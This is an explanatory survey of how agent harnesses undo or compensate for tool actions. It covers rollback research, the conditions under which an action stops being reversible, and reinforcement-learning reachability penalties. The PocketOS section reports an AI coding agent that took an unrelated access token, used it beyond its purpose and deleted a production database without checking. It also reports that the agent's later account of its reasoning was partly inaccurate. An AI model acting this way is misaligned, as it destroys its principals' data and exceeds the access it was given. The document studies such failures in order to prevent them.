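RAC then adds a summary to the agent's context. In one example from Perera and colleagues, an agent changes a traveller's flight, fails to change the hotel, and would next charge a fee for the changes. RAC restores the original flight, and the agent can see from the summary that it should not charge the fee.

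RAC first looks for a compensating tool that a developer has declared, either in the agent's settings or in the original tool's description under the Model Context Protocol. For example, the description of a flight-booking tool can name the tool that cancels bookings. If no pair is declared, RAC uses a language model to choose a compensating tool and work out its inputs. If that also fails, RAC treats the original call as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error for every unpaired tool would interfere with harmless ones, such as a command that prints text. But the same default treats sending an email as having no side effects. Although RAC could not unsend the email in any case, a harness could at least tell staff that it was sent.

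Perera and colleagues object to relying on prompts for recovery because success then depends on the model's reasoning and the examples in the prompt. Failures and retries also lengthen the context, which makes mistakes more likely. They criticise SagaLLM for using a language model to write the code that carries out the plan, choose each compensation and find its inputs, since an error in any of these steps can leave effects that should have been undone.

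RAC avoids only part of this dependence, because in most of Perera and colleagues' tests it also used a language model to choose compensations and their inputs. But RAC gets the list of completed steps from the log, so a model that has forgotten a hotel booking can't leave it out of the clean-up. The researchers also tried hand-written pairs on seven planning problems, and both versions succeeded in every run. The model's task may have been fairly easy, because the tool set already included the compensating tools.

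### How Robust Agent Compensation performed

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM. SagaLLM's published code failed when they ran it, and its developers did not reply, so the researchers repaired it themselves. Their SagaLLM results are for this repaired version. They ran each problem three times, mainly with the Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

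In simulated customer service, an agent succeeded if it completed a task or declined it without leaving side effects. RAC succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of tasks, about the same as SagaLLM. The ordinary agent succeeded in 82 per cent of airline tasks, 90 per cent of retail tasks and 45 per cent of telecom tasks. The benchmark counts completed tasks separately only in telecom, where RAC completed 99 per cent and SagaLLM 2 per cent. RAC also used 176,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) compared with SagaLLM's 100,000, probably because it was doing the work that SagaLLM declined.

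On five planning problems whose descriptions listed the possible failures, the ordinary agent succeeded every time and often used about as many resources as RAC or fewer. RAC did have an advantage over SagaLLM. On one problem, SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens and took nearly eleven minutes, while RAC used 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds.

Perera and colleagues added three problems with failures that the task description did not mention, and these are the more informative tests. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

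| Unannounced failure | Ordinary agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

With the weaker model, RAC did better than prompting alone on two of the three problems. With GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent handled the permanent breakdowns as well as RAC did. The flight problem most resembles a saga, since the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. No method solved it with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute the cases where the stronger model did worse to hallucination, and say they need more results to draw firm conclusions. With three runs per cell, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance. The paper reports RAC's score on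 one of the five earlier problems as three out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

Perera and colleagues say that RAC is at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery based on language models in both time and tokens on complex problems. In the flight test, though, RAC used about twice as many tokens as SagaLLM, while taking less than half as long. When they removed the limits on SagaLLM for the permanent breakdowns, it replanned ten times, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before failing.

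RAC always compensates for everything it has logged. If an agent has booked six of the seven hotels for a tour and the last booking fails, even after retries and alternatives, RAC cancels all six. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues address the question of how far to roll back, although for tasks in which the user changes the instructions and nothing has failed. Their rule, called earliest-conflict rollback, has three steps:

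1. Go through the completed actions from the beginning, and find the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instructions. A language model judges each possible conflict.
2. Keep everything before that action. Reverse or compensate for that action and everything after it.
3. Cut the context back to the same point and plan the remaining work from there.

They prove that this rollback point minimises the cost of compensation plus discarded work, under three assumptions. The first is that the work done so far fits the new instructions if and only if all its compensable and irreversible actions do. The other two are that neither the cost of compensation nor the amount of discarded work falls as the agent rolls back further. The agent should therefore roll back only as far as it must. They also claim that this point is the unique minimum, but the assumptions allow both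 quantities to stay level, so other points might have the same total cost.

The proof compares only rollback points, and the cheapest response may not be a rollback. Suppose the agent has booked the hotel, flight and permit in that order, and the traveller asks for a different hotel in the same town. The hotel booking is the first action that conflicts with the request, so the rule requires the agent to reverse all three. The agent pays 80 to cancel the hotel and flight, but it can't reverse the permit. Cancelling only the hotel would cost 20 and leave the flight and permit in place. A dependency graph like SagaLLM's could show that the flight doesn't depend on the hotel.

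The published procedure also compensates actions from oldest to newest, whereas a saga goes from newest to oldest. The order doesn't matter for independent actions, but compensating the oldest first could fail if a later action depends on an earlier one, as the customer's order depends on the account.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, the set of simulated tasks from which their results on the reversibility ratio also come. The main experiment had 1,008 runs, 144 for each method:

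| Response to the new instructions | Quality (1 to 5) | Discarded steps per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Reverse everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Continue without reversing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the new instructions | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The rule discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than a full restart, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. But the rule used about 17 per cent more tokens, so it preserved more completed work without reducing computation.

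The ratio of 14.6 depends heavily on when the new instructions arrived. Each change contradicted the agent's first compensable action, and the rule discarded less than one step per run on average. This suggests that the change usually came immediately after the conflicting action, when there was little else to reverse. In a run that Zhai and colleagues describe in detail, the conflicting action was the last of nine. If the change had come five steps later, the rule would have discarded those steps too, and its advantage would have been much smaller.

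The benefit of reversing anything also varied with the model. Compared with simply continuing, the rule improved quality by 0.33 points with DeepSeek-V3, 0.18 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 with GPT-4o mini. With DeepSeek-V3, it helped most when the user added a restriction, raising the score from 1.92 to 2.72. It made no real difference when the user added a requirement.

The researchers simulated StreamBench's tools and labelled them in advance, so they never tested the rule on a wrong label, a refused cancellation or a timeout. With real tools, the search for conflicts would miss a compensable action wrongly labelled as reversible, and the agent would keep that action and everything built on it.

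## What changes the class of the same action

Zhai and colleagues gave every tool in their simulations one label and treated the share of reversible tools in a task as knowable before the agent starts. That is reasonable when researchers build the tools themselves. Outside a simulation, the same tool can make one change that takes a second to undo and another that nobody can undo, so the class depends on the call and its circumstances. Seven things can change the class: the call's arguments, the state saved beforehand, the principal's authority, the time left for recovery, later work by other people, what outsiders have seen, and earlier calls.

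### Arguments

Railway hosts other companies' applications and databases. Leaving one field out of a request to delete a customer's storage volume on Railway can make the deletion immediate instead of recoverable. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* shows a version of the function that handles these requests. If the request sets a flag for delayed deletion and identifies both the user and the change being deployed, the function schedules the deletion for 48 hours later, and the customer can cancel it. Otherwise, it deletes the volume at once.

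Waghmare and Sufi handle missing arguments in the opposite way. Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect, and an argument can lower that class only if a rule describes that specific safe form. A call with a missing or unfamiliar argument keeps the higher class. Their example of a safe form is the preview option on a file-editing tool. In a small check, two previews left the file's bytes unchanged, while four real edits changed the file. Even careful reviewers can still miss an argument. An AI system that helped them review their labels recommended "no effect" for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option that makes the tool write its results to a file.

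### The state someone saved first

*CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for agents working on shared data in which every tool has three parts. The first runs just before the action and saves whatever the undo will need, which for a dropped database means a copy of its structure and rows. The second performs the action, and the third reverses it. The command to drop the database is the same with or without the first part, but the data can be recovered only if the first part has saved a copy.

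Waghmare and Sufi found the same contrast in SQLite. Their agent tool for updating rows committed each update before it returned, so a later ROLLBACK had no open transaction to undo in either of two test databases. When the harness had saved the old values first, a second update restored them in both databases.

For a file, it is fairly clear what to save. *L3M*, a harness from Amazon, records the previous contents of files in a journal before the agent edits them. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) give a machine-checked proof that the harness can undo a recorded edit by restoring the exact bytes it replaced, assuming the underlying store returns the bytes it was given. For other kinds of object, the obvious undo may miss part of the state.

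### Undo commands that miss part of the state

Waghmare and Sufi tested this on Git and SQLite by running six existing agent tools, unmodified, in 16 scenarios. Each scenario used two sample texts, which gave 32 observations. Repeating the whole test produced the same outcomes.

Git records a project's history as a chain of commits, and a soft reset is the usual way to undo one. It moves the project back one commit without changing the files or the staging area, which holds what the next commit will contain. After an ordinary commit, a soft reset restored everything the researchers measured in both cases tested. It did not do so when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps small marker files that identify the other line of work and hold a draft message. Committing removes these files, and the soft reset did not bring them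 back in either case. The project's files looked right, but Git no longer had a record that a merge was under way. If the user then committed again, the new commit would have no link to the other line of work.

Waghmare and Sufi's registry labeled the agent's Git commit tool R1, or restorable. They conclude that the label needs a condition, but they do not claim that every other way of recovering the merge would fail. Another Git tool removes changes from the staging area. Staging the file again restored the earlier state only if the version originally staged matched the one on disk. If the user had kept editing after staging, the newer version was staged instead.

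In SQLite, dropping a newly created table restored the original structure and rows in both cases. But when the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained in both.

Closing a browser tab is harder to classify, because what text survives depends on how the web page saves it and how the user tries to get it back. Waghmare and Sufi typed two sample drafts into five kinds of editor, then closed the tab. They ran 46 cases in Chromium (the open-source browser Chrome is built on), 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated each case once. The table shows what text they recovered.

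| How the page saved the draft | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Restoring the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Restoring the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Text box, saved for the session | Nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Text box, saved in the browser at every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
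| Text box, only the first edit saved | First edit | Full draft | First edit |
| Rich-text editor, not saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile gave the same results for the four text boxes as opening the address again. With a fresh profile, every text box was empty.

The registry labels closing a tab R3 (hard to recover), and the reviewer rated closing the browser R4 (irreversible), but neither label fits every row. An agent closing a tab usually can't tell which kind of editor the page uses, and neither could a person looking at two similar text boxes. The researchers controlled Safari through its desktop interface and ran the other two browsers without a visible window, so the differences between columns may not come from the browsers themselves. They did not test drafts that a website saves on its server.

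### Who is able to undo it

A deletion that an agent cannot reverse may be reversible by someone else. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), which proposes rules for the harness (the software that runs an agent), counts an effect as irreversible if the harness cannot restore the prior state by itself. Under this definition, deleting a file from a remote store that the harness does not control is irreversible, even if the store's owner keeps old copies for a month. The definition suits a harness that has to decide whether to act without help, but it would mislead staff who wanted to know whether to contact the owner to recover the file.

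An action's class can depend on who is trying to undo it, so a classification is incomplete unless it states whose recovery options it describes. Fortune (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to erase the live site, including a database with years of course data. He could not undo the deletion himself, but he eventually recovered the data with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The deletion was irreversible for his agent, but Grigorev could recover the data if someone at AWS was willing and able to help, which he could not have counted on beforehand.

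### How long the undo remains possible

Many ways of undoing an action expire. Kang and colleagues' scoring rules give an undo with a limit its full weight if the limit still holds in the state after the action, and zero if it does not. If a hotel accepts free cancellations until 24 hours before arrival, a booking made two days ahead gets the full weight and one made the evening before gets zero. A booking made 25 hours ahead also gets the full weight, although the agent has only an hour to notice a mistake.

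Whether an undo window is long enough depends on how soon somebody finds the error. When Railway delays the deletion of a volume, it emails the customer's administrators and waits 48 hours before destroying the data on disk. If an agent deletes the volume on a Friday evening and nobody reads email until Monday, the window will close before anyone knows the undo is needed.

Backups expire too. According to Railway's *Backups* page, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. Suppose an agent corrupts some customer records. The most recent clean backup could have been made just before the mistake or almost a full interval earlier, which gives these limits:

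| Schedule | Time to notice the mistake | Work lost by restoring the clean backup |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 5 to 6 days | Up to a day before the mistake, and everything after it |
| Weekly | 20 to 27 days | Up to a week before the mistake, and everything after it |
| Monthly | 59 to 89 days | Up to 30 days before the mistake, and everything after it |

A customer with all three schedules who finds the error on the second day loses little. By the tenth day, every daily backup contains the corruption, and the newest clean copy may be a week older than the mistake. Recovery is now less complete, even though the agent has done nothing further.

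A harness may also deliberately end the period in which an action can be undone. *CoAgent* defines a commit as the point after which there will be no undo, so its system deletes the saved state once the agent's session commits. This saves storage, but anyone who finds a mistake later will need another copy of that state to restore it.

### Later work by other people

The test for a simple undo, *u*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*, doesn't account for changes other people make between the action and the undo. Suppose an agent rewrites a paragraph of a shared document, and a colleague then corrects a date elsewhere in the document. Restoring the old version passes the test but also brings back the wrong date.

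Waghmare and Sufi measured how often this happens under three ways of recovering a file:

- restore the saved copy whatever has happened since;
- restore it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit;
- carry out a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removes the agent's changes and keeps the others.

The experiment used four versions of a text file, with plain or accented characters and two styles of line ending. Three scenarios varied the colleague's later edit, and in a fourth the harness could not save the original. This gave 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 observations. The table shows the first three scenarios, and every result held for all four files.

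| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's edit erased | No action; file left as it was | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit erased | No action; file left as it was | No action; file left as it was |

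When the harness could not save the original, it treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it, again for all four files.

The merge does better than the saved copy because it is meant to produce a different result. *Baseline* (2025), which proposes a way to record the history of data, defines selective undo as reaching the state that would exist if one operation had never happened but all later ones had. If *b* is the colleague's edit, the current file is *b*(*a*(*s*)) and selective undo should produce *b*(*s*). This is easy to work out when the edits are in separate paragraphs. But if the colleague corrected the spelling of a word the agent had written, the correction doesn't apply to the original text, so a person has to decide what the file should say.

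In the Git and SQLite tests, the undo could remove someone else's later work. The documented undo for a Git commit moves the project back one commit from the latest. When another contributor had committed after the agent, the undo removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place in both cases, though the contributor's file survived on disk. In SQLite, someone added a row to a table the agent had created, and the harness then dropped the table. The database matched its original state in both cases, but the new row was lost. Checks for later changes stopped both kinds of undo. For updates to existing rows, a reverse update that ran only if the row still held the agent's value worked when a different row had changed and did nothing when the same row had changed.

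The files and databases were all synthetic, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular claims about recovery. The counts therefore show that a failure can happen, but not how common it is. The later writer always finished before the undo started, so the experiments did not cover a colleague who saves a file between the harness's check and its restoration, and who could still lose work.

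Later work can depend on an agent's action without touching the same file, as when the shop's order system charged postage under the wrong settings. The system in *DART* (2026) refuses to roll back a step once a later, committed step has used its output. This avoids breaking the later step but leaves the original mistake for someone else to fix. *EvoUndo* (2026), which studies how to undo changes that agents make to their own harnesses, reports that selective undo works less well when later changes affect the same structured part. An agent's mistake can therefore become harder to undo as people build on its work.

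### What outsiders have seen

Suppose an agent posts a company's confidential price list on the company's public website and takes it down a minute later. The website is now as it was before, but anyone who loaded the page during that minute still has the prices.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a deployment can lower the class of a private file edit by saving the file first, but saving the file cannot lower the class of sending it to someone. A backup can restore information the owner has lost, but it cannot remove the copy the recipient has.

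In L3M, Eisenach and colleagues similarly separate whether an agent may act without asking from whether its action can be undone. Rewinding an agent restores the files in the journal, but it does not undo a web request that has already left the machine or a push, which copies commits to a shared server. Their harness still lets the agent take some of these actions without asking if its permissions limit in advance where the data can go.

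An edit to a public page is reversible only if no outsider has seen or acted on it, and the owner may not be able to tell whether anyone has. Server logs could show that nobody loaded the page, if the site keeps them and no other service has stored a copy. The kind of information exposed also affects what can be done afterwards. A company can change a leaked password but not its customers' home addresses, and a competitor who has seen next month's prices may already have adjusted its own.

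### Sequence

Suppose the shop has its order data on a storage volume and a current copy elsewhere. If an agent deletes either one, staff can recreate it from the other. If the agent deletes the other before they do, staff have nothing to restore from, so the second deletion is irreversible.

A gate that assessed both calls before the agent started would therefore approve two deletions it should not approve together. The gate has to assess the second call in the state the first one left. A record of the current session is not always enough, because the two deletions can be months apart. One agent might delete old backups in January to save storage, and another might delete the volume in June. Each would have good reason to think its deletion was safe.

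Reading a customer's records changes nothing, and neither does an ordinary request to a website, but a request that includes the records in its URL discloses them. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard raises the class of outgoing calls after an agent has read data.

A single call can also contain the whole dangerous sequence. Railway's page on backups warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

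### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, kept its live production database on Railway. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the volume that held the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing the company's web addresses, but the agent used it to send one deletion request to Railway's API. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and Railway did not require confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds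 and also removed the volume's backups.

Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some renters had arrived to collect cars that Saturday morning, and the rental companies had no record of who they were.

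Crane's account was accurate about what he could recover at the time, but the data still existed. Mason Leib (2026) reports for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday. Tom's Hardware reproduces a post by Crane dated Monday 27 April, a difference that time zones might explain. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, but most of the delay came before they connected. The OECD incident monitor's entry of 27 April, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still recorded "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups.

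Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume at once. It also deleted the backup records, so the backups looked unavailable on the website. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab and Cooper both mention the two kinds of backup, but neither says which one Railway used to restore the database.

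The same deletion therefore falls into different classes, depending on who was trying to recover the data and when:

| Principal and time | Available recovery | Class for the data |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, just after the call | None through the interface it used | Irreversible |
| Crane, on the Saturday | A three-month-old backup and manual rebuilding | Partial mitigation |
| Railway, once it looked for a copy | A surviving copy | Recoverable, with the provider's help |
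| Any customer making the same call a week later | Cancellation within 48 hours | Simple undo |

The last row reflects a change that Railway made within days of the incident. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, says that the old call deleted volumes "with no recovery path". Customers had no way to recover a deleted volume, although Railway's staff had just recovered one.

The agent lacked the most important fact, that the volume held production data. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but nothing in the request identified the environment it would affect. The agent also called the deletion irreversible, which turned out to be wrong for Railway.

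Crane did not know that a token he had created for managing web addresses could delete a volume, or that Railway had a surviving copy. Railway's documentation warned that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, though he describes the warning as buried. If he had read it, the correct label for the call, given what he knew, would have been "irreversible", because only Railway knew about the other copy. The most useful facts for stopping the agent were which environment the volume was attached to and what the token allowed, and a gate could have obtained both by querying Railway's system.

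Recovering the data did not undo the disruption to the rental companies. It also created more work, since any bookings they had entered in the old database over the weekend would have to be merged with the recovered one.

Other customers then asked Railway for the same kind of recovery. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a business cites the PocketOS recovery and asks Railway to restore its bookings and financial records after a database command removed all the tables. The reply was that PocketOS had lost a volume, for which Railway had a snapshot, whereas this customer's volume was intact and only its contents were gone. Losing the tables was as bad for the business as losing the volume, but Railway could not reverse a single command inside a customer's database.

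Another customer, muckenhammer-create, had replaced a volume by mistake. A reply in *Production Data Loss* says that a deleted volume can be restored for 48 hours, but that there is "no path forward" for a wiped one. After a crash in May, Railway's support bot told the customer in *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart* that the company had no internal snapshots unless the customer had turned on backups. The bot's statement is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's about disaster backups, unless Railway uses those only when a whole volume is lost. A customer trying to classify a deletion in advance would have had to know which of these statements applied.

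## Reversibility and impact in reinforcement learning

Railway's customers had to work out from documentation and support replies whether anyone could recover a deletion. Between 2012 and 2021, researchers in reinforcement learning tried to build programs that could learn for themselves which actions they could undo. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The literature also calls such a program an agent, but "learner" is a clearer name here. The programs in this work were simulated robots and characters in small games, and they contained no language model.

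Researchers worried that a robot that crashes during training cannot practise any further, so they developed methods that predict whether a learner can get back to an earlier state. They also worried that a learner may destroy something its reward leaves out. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. This second worry led to methods that penalize a learner for the options its actions remove.

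### States, actions and reachability

Both kinds of method describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the description of the state has to include everything that matters for the future. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

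Reachability is how surely and how quickly a learner can get from one state to another. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

R(*x*; *y*) = max over all policies of E[γ^*N*]

where *N* is the number of steps the policy takes to get from *x* to *y*, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a state one certain step away scores 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81 and an unreachable state scores 0. If γ is 1, speed doesn't matter and the formula gives the highest probability of ever arriving. In a world without chance, an action has an exact undo, perhaps of several steps, if the prior state still has an undiscounted reachability of 1 afterwards. Researchers in symbolic planning, who write out each action's conditions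 and effects by hand, treat finding that undo as a search problem.

The formula takes the maximum over all policies, so it describes what the best possible policy could do, even though the learner may not know that policy.

### Exploring without losing the way back

Before 2012, most algorithms for exploring an unknown environment had guarantees that assumed any state was reachable from any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) pointed out that few physical systems are like this. For example, a robot helicopter can't recover on its own after a crash.

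Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that a learner should explore only in ways that preserve its ability to return home. They call an exploration policy safe at level δ if, when the learner is recalled at a random moment, a single return policy chosen in advance would bring it home with a probability of at least δ. The method starts from a belief, which assigns probabilities to the different ways the world might work. It first computes the policy with the best chance of getting home from each state, then the exploration policy expected to yield the most new information while keeping the chance of return at least δ. It repeats both steps as the learner discovers more. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The method therefore imposes a stricter condition that is easy to compute, which keeps the learner safe but may rule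 out some safe policies.

They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up them. The researchers measured how much it reduced the uncertainty in its map over 15,000 steps:

| Exploration | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No safety condition | 3,214 |
| Return probability at least 0.98 | 7,680 |
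| At least 0.90 | 12,660 |
| At least 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, which ended its exploration, so even the rover with the most cautious setting learned more. Caution wouldn't always help a software agent in this way, because an agent that deletes a customer's database can carry on with its task while someone else bears the loss.

Moldovan and Abbeel also gave counter-examples to simpler definitions of safety, and two of them are directly relevant to classifying tool calls. In one, the same first action begins a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and another policy that always ends in a state with no exit, so the action cannot be labelled safe or unsafe by itself. The shop's two deletions, of a backup and then the original, follow the same pattern.

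In the other example, the learner assigns equal probability to two worlds. Both have a way back, but in different directions. Moldovan and Abbeel count the outward step as unsafe because the learner would have no information about which direction is right. Jer Crane was in a similar position after the PocketOS deletion, since he didn't know about the surviving copy.

An agent can cause harm even when it is able to return to where it started. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared several explorers on Martian terrain and concluded that a learner needs both a way back and a separate check on the safety of the states it visits. One explorer checked whether it could return, but every state was reachable in its model of the terrain, so the check never stopped it.

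### A policy that learns to undo

Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs a description of how the world might work. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) removes this requirement by training two policies together. The forward policy learns the task, and the reset policy learns to return the environment to its starting state. The learner alternates between them, so it practises undoing its work as often as doing it.

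The reset policy also works as a gate. Before the learner takes an action, it checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action, which is the total reward the reset policy can expect if it takes over right after the action. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed. If the value is below a threshold, the learner drops the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, the gate lets the learner go further from the starting point.

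The gate makes mistakes, especially early in training, and a person then has to restore the environment by hand, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset. In their small grid world, raising the gate's threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the learner eventually matched ordinary training with half the hard resets. In another, where a running robot could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned a higher reward.

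Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The agent can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. Their method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. The experiments were all in simulation, where a program can check exactly whether the environment is back in its starting state.

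Leave No Trace declares a state irreversible once the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row, which the paper describes as a necessary but not sufficient condition. On the puck task, allowing four attempts instead of one reduced hard resets by a further factor of 2.5. Many of the states that a single failure would have marked as irreversible were therefore recoverable on a later attempt. One failed undo is similarly weak evidence that a tool call is irreversible.

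### Learning which way time runs

In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) measured reversibility without training a reset policy. They used the fact that a film of a vase breaking looks wrong when played backwards, but a film of a person walking across a room may not. They recorded a learner taking random actions and trained a neural network to assign each state a number, *h*, that tends to increase along the recordings. A second term in the training objective penalises large changes in *h*, which stops it from growing without limit.

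A simple case shows why the result measures reversibility. Suppose a recording contains moves between two states, a fraction *p* of them forward and the rest backward, and let Δ be the difference in *h* between the states. The average increase per move is (2*p* − 1)Δ. If the penalty is λ times the squared change, the best value is

Δ = (2*p* − 1) / (2λ)

Δ is zero when moves in both directions are equally common (*p* = 0.5) and highest when the backward move is never observed (*p* = 1). Rahaman and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the learner's reward whenever *h* rises, which discourages irreversible actions without forbidding them.

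In a 7 by 7 grid containing vases, *h* stayed level while the learner moved around, but it jumped whenever the learner broke a vase. The jumps were similar in size, so the network was in effect counting broken vases. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, *h* rose sharply when a box was pushed against a wall.

The method's results depend heavily on who made the recordings. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of a kintsugi artist at work, broken pots come before whole ones, so the network would learn that pots normally go from broken to whole. Rahaman and colleagues use random actions to avoid this, but random actions have the opposite fault. An agent pressing buttons at random would almost never restore a database from a backup, so every deletion would look permanent, even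 on a system where an administrator could quickly reverse it.

Any quantity that only increases can also mislead the network. When the researchers added a clock to the state, *h* rose with it at every step, though the jumps in *h* when vases broke were still mostly visible. Real computer systems contain many such signals, including timestamps, log files and order numbers.

Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues turned the same intuition into a ranking task in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). They trained a network to predict which of two observations from the same recording came first. If the network can nearly always predict the order, something irreversible probably separates the two. If its predictions are no better than chance, the learner has probably moved between them in both directions. The researchers used this estimate either to penalise actions that looked irreversible or to reject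 them and choose again. In some synthetic tasks, their learners avoided side effects entirely, even without access to the task's reward. This method also depends on the recordings, because two states that always appear in the same order may have a return path that was never taken.

### Charging for lost options

A rule that forbids irreversible actions breaks down when the task requires one. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with a robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only the eggs are necessary. Instead of forbidding such actions, they subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

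reward − β × *d*(*s*; *b*)

Here *s* is the current state, *b* is a baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* departs from *b*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

The simplest choice for *d* is 1 − R(*s*; *b*), which is high when the learner can no longer reach the baseline. Its weakness is that any irreversible action brings the penalty to its maximum, so the penalty is no greater for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a learner has to move a box out of its way and can push it to the side or into a corner. Neither push can be exactly undone, because the learner ends up on the other side of the box. The learner therefore took the shorter route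 and wedged the box in the corner.

Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the learner has lost access to:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(R(*b*; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over every state *x* in the set of states *S*, and |*S*| is the number of states. Each state contributes the amount by which it is harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline. States that are easier to reach contribute nothing. Pushing the box into the corner makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it incurs a larger penalty than pushing the box aside, and the learner chose the longer, safer route.

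Consider a file with three possible states: the original, an edited version with a backup of the original, and deleted with no backup. The baseline is the original, from which an agent can reach all three states. After the edit, the agent can restore the backup, keep the edit or delete everything, so it can still reach all three. After the deletion, it can reach only the deleted state. Without discounting, every reachability is 1 or 0:

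- Edit: (1/3) × (0 + 0 + 0) = 0
- Deletion: (1/3) × (1 + 1 + 0) = 2/3

With a discount factor of 0.9, the edit scores about 0.03, because the original is now one step away instead of zero, and the deletion scores about 0.63. Discounting therefore adds a small penalty for the effort of undoing an action, which the earlier distinction between completeness and burden was partly meant to capture.

Suppose the agent also sends an email, and a customer reads it. If the state description covers only the file, the state is the same before and after, so the email scores 0. Adding a field for whether the customer has read the email doubles the number of states from three to six. Sending the email then makes the three states in which the customer hasn't read it unreachable, so it scores 3/6, or 1/2. The formula can handle an email only if someone has already recognised that reading it can't be undone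 and has found a way to record that it was read.

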